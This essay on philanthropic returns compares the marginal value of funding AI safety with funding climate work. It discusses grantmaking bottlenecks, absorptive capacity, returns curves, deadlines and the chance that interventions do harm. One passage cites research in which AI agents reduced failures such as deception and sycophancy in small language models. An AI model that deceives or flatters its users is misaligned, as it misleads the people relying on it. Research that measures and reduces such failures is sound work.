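Manifund's new programme, grantmaking.ai, has $1 million for small grants. By July 2026 it had received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications and screened out 143.

At least 58 endorsed applications therefore got nothing from the round. At the average grant size, funding them all would have cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.1% of the AI safety giving expected for 2026. These projects were short of money, though some may have found it elsewhere, and an endorsement in a small round doesn't prove that a project would meet a large funder's standards.

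Reviewers screened out 143 of the other 490 applications, which suggests that many proposals were unsuitable. The remaining 347 may have been mediocre, or may have included good projects that a reviewer with more time would have recognised. The 6% success rate is therefore consistent with any of the three shortages.

The first round of the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had a similar success rate but used a different selection process. UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Before the final decision, its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Some proposals become good only after someone has spent time on them, so a lack of good projects can result from having too few grantmakers.

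Small grants also cost more to evaluate relative to their size. If checking an application takes $5,000 of staff time, it adds 25% to the cost of a $20,000 grant but only 0.05% to that of a $10 million grant. *We're building grantmaking.ai* gives this as a reason for offering grants of $5,000–50,000, which large funders often can't evaluate cost-effectively. A donor who already knows the people involved may avoid most of this cost, so a small donor's next dollar could do more good than a large funder's in the same field. The organisers of grantmaking.ai hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but had announced no second round by November.

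#### Project Tailwind

Large funders have more trouble finding people to run big new projects. Coefficient Giving describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress in *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders of AI safety organisations. It offers founders $200,000 to $2 million to start, $2–20 million for the next stage, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand. It is also hiring talent scouts and paying a bounty to people who refer successful founders.

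Project Tailwind is good evidence that Coefficient Giving has more money than projects it wants to fund at this scale, because a funder short of money would have little reason to pay people to find applicants. The lack of founders makes the lack of grantmakers worse, because finding a gap in the field, recruiting a founder and helping to set up an organisation takes much more staff time than answering an application. Project Tailwind has no deadline, but Coefficient Giving may close it if too many submissions arrive, so its capacity to read proposals is also limited.

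Relieving the shortage takes time because experienced grantmakers have to train new ones. Coefficient Giving wrote in September that it was hiring aggressively, but its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October. It may have filled the posts, or it may have taken on as many newcomers as it could manage.

Coefficient Giving has two reasons for not growing more slowly. It thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, in which case cheaper research done later could come too late. It also expects a wave of new donors, and because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers money today worth more than money in two years.

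### A scenario for 2028 and after

Chuzeville estimates the size of that wave in a scenario model from July 2026. In the base case, money available for "strict" AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly level until 2035. About $3.68 billion a year would come from the founders of the AI company Anthropic and $3.17 billion from the OpenAI Foundation. The jump comes in 2028 because Chuzeville assumes that both sources can turn much of their company stakes into cash that year.

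The field can use only $0.92 billion responsibly that year, or 13% of what is available. From 2028 to 2032, total funding would be $34.2 billion, of which donors would have spent about $14 billion and left about $20 billion unused. The field's capacity catches up with annual funding in 2033 and reaches $14.86 billion a year by 2035, more than twice what donors then provide.

Chuzeville defines AI safety much more narrowly than Manifund does, so their dollar totals are not directly comparable. The $1.85 billion that funders may give in 2026 is twice what Chuzeville considers usable in 2028. But Chuzeville expects the field's use of money to grow 4.2-fold between 2025 and 2028, and the same growth would take Manifund's 2025 total to about $2.4 billion. Funders expect to increase their giving 3.3-fold in one year.

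If grantees use the 2026 money well, Chuzeville's estimate of absorptive capacity is probably too low. It is too early to know whether they will, because much of the money is committed over several years, which lets grantees expand more gradually than the 2026 total suggests.

The amount available is also uncertain. Chuzeville presents the model as a scenario, not a forecast, and invites criticism of its assumptions. Each additional percentage point of Anthropic owned by its founders raises the model's estimate of annual funding by about $326 million. Both sources of money depend on the value of AI companies, so a fall in the market could shrink them together. AI safety has already experienced a smaller funding collapse. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant programme backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, greatly increased the money available, and some people left their jobs to start projects.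 The fund collapsed within months, leaving more people to compete for the remaining grants.

The backlog makes the funding ratio harder to interpret. Dividing climate foundations' 2024 giving by the $6.84 billion available to AI safety in 2028 gives a ratio of 0.9, while dividing it by the $0.92 billion the field could use gives 6.5. The higher ratio reflects how much work the field would already be doing, but it doesn't show that the next dollar would be more than six times as useful as in climate. An ordinary donation would join $5.9 billion of unspent money from that year alone, and it might achieve nothing until the mid-2030s unless it reached a project that the big donors had missed.

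Hiring more grantmakers would not be enough to clear the backlog, because grantees would need more people too. At the current average of about $13 million per staff member, funders would need around 520 staff to give away $6.84 billion a year, up from 140. They could probably recruit another few hundred within a few years. But if grantees spent all of the money on people at $300,000 each, they would have to employ nearly 23,000. Finding that many capable researchers, engineers and policy experts would take much longer, unless a large share of the money could go to computing power instead.

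### AI agents in place of researchers

AI agents could help a field put new money to use quickly, because an organisation can rent more computers in days, while training a researcher takes years. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

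Donors can now fund research on problems like these without waiting for new staff. That raises absorptive capacity and should make the short-run curve less steep. The agents could try many methods because they could measure whether each one worked. Much of what AI safety donors want to fund has no such test. Nobody can quickly measure how well a proposed treaty would work, and a method that works on small models may fail on much more capable ones.

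Agents are much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between 92 pairs of AI safety proposals with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's lead over guessing could be partly luck. When Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test on newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two scored near chance and one below it.

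AI agents could worsen the shortage of grantmakers by making research cheaper without being good at choosing what to fund. If they help ten times as many people write plausible proposals, someone will still have to find the good ones. Coefficient Giving already filters out Project Tailwind submissions that appear to be AI-generated. Agents can still help with narrower tasks, such as checking budgets or summarising an applicant's past work. But *TASTE* suggests that a funder that let them choose the grants would do only slightly better than one that chose at random.

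### Climate's slower growth

Climate foundations have had more time to adjust. Their giving grew from $1.7 billion in 2019 to $6 billion in 2024, about 29% a year. Under the small model's invented rule, a field growing steadily at that rate would spend about 11% of each year's budget on growing. AI safety would spend 44% in 2026, even if it had fully adjusted to its 2025 budget. Any penalty for fast growth should therefore be much larger in AI safety, although the true percentages could be very different.

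The geographic distribution of climate funding still shows signs of limited capacity. In 2024, more than 70% of the foundation funding designated for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe, and the gap with the rest of the world had grown. Menon and Dooley attribute this partly to a shortage of organisations elsewhere that are ready to receive grants, and to funders' limited ability to vet them. Foundations also worry that recipients could not absorb much more money, and some face restrictions from their own boards or high costs when sending grants abroad.

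AI safety funders describe the same problems, but in climate philanthropy they apply to particular places. A foundation can probably increase its grants to established American groups quickly, but if the best remaining opportunities are in Africa, Asia or Latin America, the money would do more good there. Funding in these regions can grow. Foundation funding for food and agriculture in Africa, for example, rose from $30 million to nearly $80 million in one year. Where an AI safety funder might hire more grantmakers, ClimateWorks wants foundations to invest in regional climate foundations, which have the local knowledge to find and check projects.

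None of this shows how much good the extra $4.3 billion a year did. ClimateWorks tracks funding by region, sector and strategy, but not whether the grants added in 2024 cut emissions as cheaply as those made in 2019. Its figures also can't show how much of the money grantees could spend on growing, because foundations label unrestricted grants inconsistently.

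## Whether the two causes have the same returns curve

In 2021, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used different returns curves for different parts of its giving. It modelled the charities that GiveWell recommends with an η of 0.375, at which a doubling of funding cuts marginal value by 23%. Those charities' expected funding had roughly doubled since 2019. For research and advocacy it leaned towards logarithmic returns, where a doubling cuts marginal value by half.

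Its reason was that research and advocacy depend more on people, while GiveWell's top charities mostly deliver goods. One vitamin A programme that GiveWell recommends costs about $2 per child per year. With more money, the programme can buy more capsules and reach another region, where they may do slightly less good. A policy institute that doubles its budget has to find more people who understand the policy, and the next ten people it hires may be much less able than the first ten.

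This affects how a growing funder should divide its money. If it lowers the minimum value it requires of a grant by 23%, it can double its funding for a programme with an η of 0.375, but increase funding for one with logarithmic returns by only 30%.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy applied the same reasoning in reverse. Its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, and it had raised the minimum return it required from a grant. Each dollar now had to do just over 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, up from 1,100–1,200 times. Under its model, that increase should cut spending by a factor of about 4.4 if η is 0.375 and 1.7 if η is 1. Berger and Oehlsen, two of its executives, announced that support for GiveWell's recommendations would drop from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year, a factor of 3.5. Open Philanthropy acted on its model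 in making this cut, so the size of the cut is not evidence that the model is right.

Berger and Oehlsen's second reason for the flat curve is that GiveWell expected $421 million from other donors in 2024, enough to cover many of its best grants whatever Open Philanthropy did. If Open Philanthropy raised its own contribution from $100 million to $200 million, the total would grow by only 19%, and marginal value would fall by about 6%. This reason concerns one funder's share of a field, not the field's η, so only the difference between goods and people is relevant to comparing climate with AI safety.

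### How much of each cause depends on scarce people

Climate philanthropy could have consisted mostly of things like tree planting and clean cookstoves, which resemble vitamin capsules. Giving Green (2025), which recommends climate charities, began in 2019 by evaluating carbon offsets. It found that many overpromised, and it now steers donors towards changing policies and markets. Foundations also spend heavily on this kind of work. Adding up the annual averages that Esmaeili and colleagues report for 2019–2023 gives this rough picture:

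| Climate work | Foundation funding per year ($m) | Dependence on scarce people |
|---|---|---|
| Public engagement, governance and law, core support, sustainable finance | 1,280 | High |
| Energy, buildings, transport, industry, cities | 1,000 | Probably high for policy, lower for projects |
| Forests, food and agriculture | 540 | Mixed |
| Carbon removal, methane and other super pollutants | 260 | Mixed, with some spending on equipment |
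| Other | 415 | Unknown |

The rows add up to slightly more than the $3.3 billion average, probably because of rounding. The last column is a judgement, because most of the labels show a grant's subject, not what it paid for. A grant for clean electricity could pay for solar panels or for a lawyer who knows how to get a power line approved. Even land projects can need specialists. The Tenure Facility, which foundations helped launch in 2017, helps Indigenous peoples secure rights to their forests, which takes negotiators and local partners as well as money.

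Nobody publishes a similar breakdown for AI safety. A little under half of the money Coefficient Giving put into technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 came from its technical team. Technical research needs researchers and computing power, and training programmes need experienced mentors. Policy work may depend on people most of all. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants in the area, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that the funder had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants, partly because very few people had the right interests, skills and experience.

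Both causes rely heavily on people, which is a reason to start with similar values of η. It would therefore be a mistake to give climate the curve for vitamin capsules and AI safety the curve for research. Climate's η might be somewhat lower because climate has more room for large physical projects, but AI safety's might be lower instead if computing power and AI agents can replace many researchers.

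### Why the funding ratio is no longer enough

On isoelastic curves with different values of η, the comparison becomes

advantage of AI safety = (K for AI safety ÷ K for climate) × (climate funding)^(η for climate) ÷ (AI safety funding)^(η for AI safety)

where K is each cause's scale constant, the number that sets the height of its marginal value curve. If the two values of η are equal, the funding terms combine into R^η, and only the ratio matters. If they differ, the amounts matter too. Suppose η is 0.375 for climate and 1 for AI safety, and both budgets double. The funding ratio stays the same, but the next dollar loses 23% of its value in climate and 50% in AI safety, so AI safety's advantage shrinks by 35%.

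A donor can't avoid this by assuming the two constants are equal, because their relative size depends on the unit of money. A spreadsheet by Open Philanthropy uses an η of 0.375 for health in low-income countries and 0.5 for health in rich ones. With money in millions of dollars, the constants are 0.213 and 0.085, so the one for low-income countries is 2.5 times as large. For the same programmes with money in single dollars, the constants would be about 38 and 85, so the one for rich countries would be more than twice as large.

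The spreadsheet deals with this by anchoring each curve to a judgement about value at one level of funding. For health in low-income countries, the judgement is that the next dollar is worth 800 times the benchmark when annual funding is $1 billion. The unit then doesn't matter, because K changes with it.

For climate and AI safety, one possible anchor is a budget at which the next dollar would do equal good in both. With a shared curve, "equal k" means that this holds at every budget. With different values of η, it can hold at only one, and the donor has to choose which. The table keeps η at 0.375 for climate and 1 for AI safety, with climate giving at $15 billion:

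| Budget at which the next dollar does equal good | AI safety's advantage at $0.57bn (2025) | AI safety's advantage at $1.85bn (expected 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| $1 billion | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 20 | 6.3 |

If the anchor is $1 billion, the next dollar does more good in AI safety than in climate in both 2025 and 2026, and climate would overtake AI safety only once AI safety giving reached about $2.8 billion. If the anchor is $100 million, AI safety is barely ahead in 2025, and by 2026 the next dollar does 2.8 times as much good in climate, even though climate still receives eight times as much money. If both causes shared a logarithmic curve, the next dollar would do 26 times as much good in AI safety as in climate in 2025, and 8 times as much in 2026.

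The result can also move the other way. If climate has logarithmic returns and cheap computing power gives AI safety an η of 0.375, anchoring at $1 billion gives AI safety a 12-fold advantage in 2026. No evidence favours any of these anchors. A donor would do better to compare actual grants at today's budgets and use η only to predict how the comparison will change as budgets grow.

### Steering larger budgets

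A climate charity can influence how many solar farms get built without paying for any. Shifting 1% of the $2.2 trillion invested in clean energy in 2025 to better uses would redirect $22 billion, more than all climate philanthropy. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, tries to do this with government money. Its 2025 climate grants supported policy work on the US Department of Energy's capacity to spend large clean energy budgets. Charity Navigator's *Climate Change Fund* describes another case, the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. The institute notes that governments have invested over $2 billion in these foods and credits its own work with part of that investment.

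Even a large total doesn't show how much money the next donation would redirect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of climate giving improves the use of another 1% of clean energy investment. When climate giving is $15 billion a year, the next dollar redirects about $2.12. If each redirected dollar does half as much additional good as a dollar spent directly on climate work, this redirection roughly doubles the value of a donation. To cancel a 26-fold advantage for AI safety, the next dollar would have to redirect about $50. A well-timed campaign might do that, but an ordinary grant probably wouldn't.

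AI safety donors can steer budgets too. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* takes inspiration from a task force on loose nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded at the end of the Soviet Union. One of the task force's reports impressed the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle Soviet arsenals. By 2013 the programme had deactivated more than 7,600 warheads. This is only one case, and a famous one, but it shows that donors can steer budgets outside climate.

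Steering also depends on politics. Founders Pledge's *Robust to Risk*, written for donors planning for 2026, says explicit climate policy is facing its hardest moment in at least a decade. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) also finds that political support for public climate finance is waning. This makes new public money harder to win, though protecting an existing programme could be very valuable. According to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*, the fund made a grant in 2025 focused on the Loan Programs Office, a part of the Department of Energy that lends to energy projects.

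### Technologies that get cheaper

Clean technologies tend to get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, so buying a solar panel slightly lowers the price of future panels for everyone. Few charities that hand out goods create a benefit like this. This effect could make the returns to climate funding fall more slowly than the funding rises, or even increase for a while, as Feng argues about solar power. Renewable energy attracted a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025.

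The size of this benefit can be worked out for a technology whose cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production. A 1% increase in total production then lowers the cost by about 0.32%. If a donor buys an extra $100 million of the technology, the saving to all buyers over the next year is

0.32 × $100 million × (this year's production ÷ all production so far)

Buyers save about $6 million for an established technology, where this year's production might be a fifth of all production so far, and about $26 million for a young one, where it might be four-fifths. The savings depend on how fast production is growing and not on the industry's total size, because in a larger industry each extra purchase lowers prices less but more buyers benefit.

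Falling costs are therefore a better argument for funding young technologies than for climate philanthropy as a whole. They also strengthen the case only to the extent that donors cause purchases that would not otherwise have happened. If a utility would have bought the same panels a month later, the donor has brought the learning forward by a month. Once a technology is cheap enough for investors to build it for profit, donor subsidies mostly pay for projects that would have been built anyway.

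Donors can get more from the same effect by funding early research or creating demand where no company yet does. Industry produces more than a third of greenhouse gas emissions but received only 2–3% of foundations' climate giving in 2019–2023. Some industrial technologies may be early enough in development to offer the larger savings. Grants for them would then do more good than the average climate grant, but that wouldn't show that they do more good than AI safety grants.

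### Work with a deadline

Money for AI safety may be worth much less after a certain date. In 2021 Muehlhauser described a possible "AI crunch time", a period when governments and companies would make the decisions that matter most. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2–15 years. Coefficient Giving now has a managing director for "Short Timelines Special Projects".

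A near deadline strengthens the case for AI safety because later donors can't fill the gaps that today's donors leave. Suppose the decisive period for AI safety ends in three years. At $1.85 billion a year, AI safety would receive another $5.6 billion before then, while climate giving at $15 billion a year would total $360 billion by 2050. Climate would therefore receive 65 times as much future funding as AI safety, though its annual funding is only 8 times as large. If the decisive period instead lasts until 2050, climate would receive 8 times as much future funding.

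But a deadline also leaves donors with fewer useful things to fund. A five-year doctoral scholarship does little to help with a decision three years away. Donors then have to concentrate on quick projects, and the people who can run those are already busy, so marginal value should fall faster as funding grows. Muehlhauser often advised individuals to build skills and credibility for later, which made more sense in 2021 than it would three years before a deadline.

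Climate work has target dates as well. Esmaeili and colleagues stress that emissions need to fall by nearly half by 2030, and concede that this goal is slipping out of reach. Later work would still be worthwhile if the goal were missed, since every fraction of a degree matters. AI safety might face a much sharper cut-off, but nobody knows when. A donor can allow for this by multiplying each project's value by the chance that it will finish in time. A 40% chance would reduce an eightfold advantage to about threefold.

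### Work that may do harm

All of these curves assume that more money does at least some good. Muehlhauser's reported remark that AI governance interventions are as likely to do harm as good challenges this assumption. His original remark, a comment under Zhang's 2021 forum post *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, is slightly weaker. He wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention, he concluded that it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". He was describing the interventions he considered rather than the grants he made, which for this reason went mostly to research and training that would help people choose better later.

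Open Philanthropy's account of its AI governance grants shows why the risk of harm matters so much. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value halves to 20. At a 38% chance of harm, which is closer to Muehlhauser's "nearly as likely", it falls to 2 units, a twentieth of the original value. A reduction that large would cut a 26-fold advantage to 1.3-fold. If the expected value is negative, a high funding ratio means that the next dollar does more harm.

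AI safety work could do harm in many ways. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe could reduce catastrophic risks, or could shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* adds that activists can turn people against the cause, that weak safety work can create false confidence, and that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its author still thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but has little confidence in that number. The list also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who thinks the odds of doing good are worse than 51 to 49 but still considers AI safety a great cause to work in.

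Those two views can both be right if the possible benefits are larger than the possible harms. A 51% chance of doing 150 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm has an expected value of 27.5 units, which is higher than in the Open Philanthropy example with a 20% chance of harm. But *Counterproductive Altruism* points out that a type of intervention can do harm overall even if almost every example of it does good, because a few disasters outweigh the rest. Success stories like the one about Soviet weapons therefore can't settle the question.

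The danger varies with the type of work. Open Philanthropy had found less of this uncertainty in technical alignment research grants than in governance grants. Funders in a growing field might also support the safest ideas first and then turn to ones whose effects are harder to predict. The marginal value of funding could then fall below zero, which neither a logarithmic nor an isoelastic curve allows. A funder planning to triple its policy grants has more reason to worry about this than someone choosing a single well-understood project.

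### Choosing within a cause

Most donors to climate or AI safety pick a particular charity or fund, and two charities in the same cause can differ more than the causes themselves do. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* argues that an intervention's funding should depend on its own cost-effectiveness, risks and timing, not on how other interventions in the same category perform. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* about the fund says that deciding by the general characteristics of causes is "likely to mislead".

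Super pollutants, for example, are gases and particles such as methane and black carbon. They account for around half of the rise in global temperature, according to Esmaeili and colleagues, but drew only $420 million from foundations in 2019–2023, or 2.6% of the total. If they are half of the climate problem, are as tractable as the rest and have logarithmic returns, the next dollar does about 20 times as much good there as in climate work as a whole, since 50% divided by 2.6% is about 20. That would cancel most of AI safety's 26-fold advantage in 2025 and more than cancel its eightfold advantage in 2026.

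The real figure is probably lower. In 2023, foundations committed $450 million over three years to super pollutants, so the gap has narrowed. A pollutant's share of warming is also a crude guide to how much good grants can do, and donors may have given so little because there were few promising projects. AI safety donors can look for neglected areas in their own field too, so it would be unfair to compare the best climate grants with the average AI safety grant.

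A donor who picks a small area gets higher returns at first, but those returns fall faster as the donor gives more. Work on super pollutants received an average of $84 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Adding another $84 million would halve the value of the next dollar there, while spreading the same sum across all climate work would lower the value of the next dollar by less than 1%. On the same assumptions, the value of the next dollar for super pollutants would fall to the climate average once funding reached about $1.6 billion a year. As with whole causes, this faster decline matters to a billionaire but not to someone with $10,000 to give.
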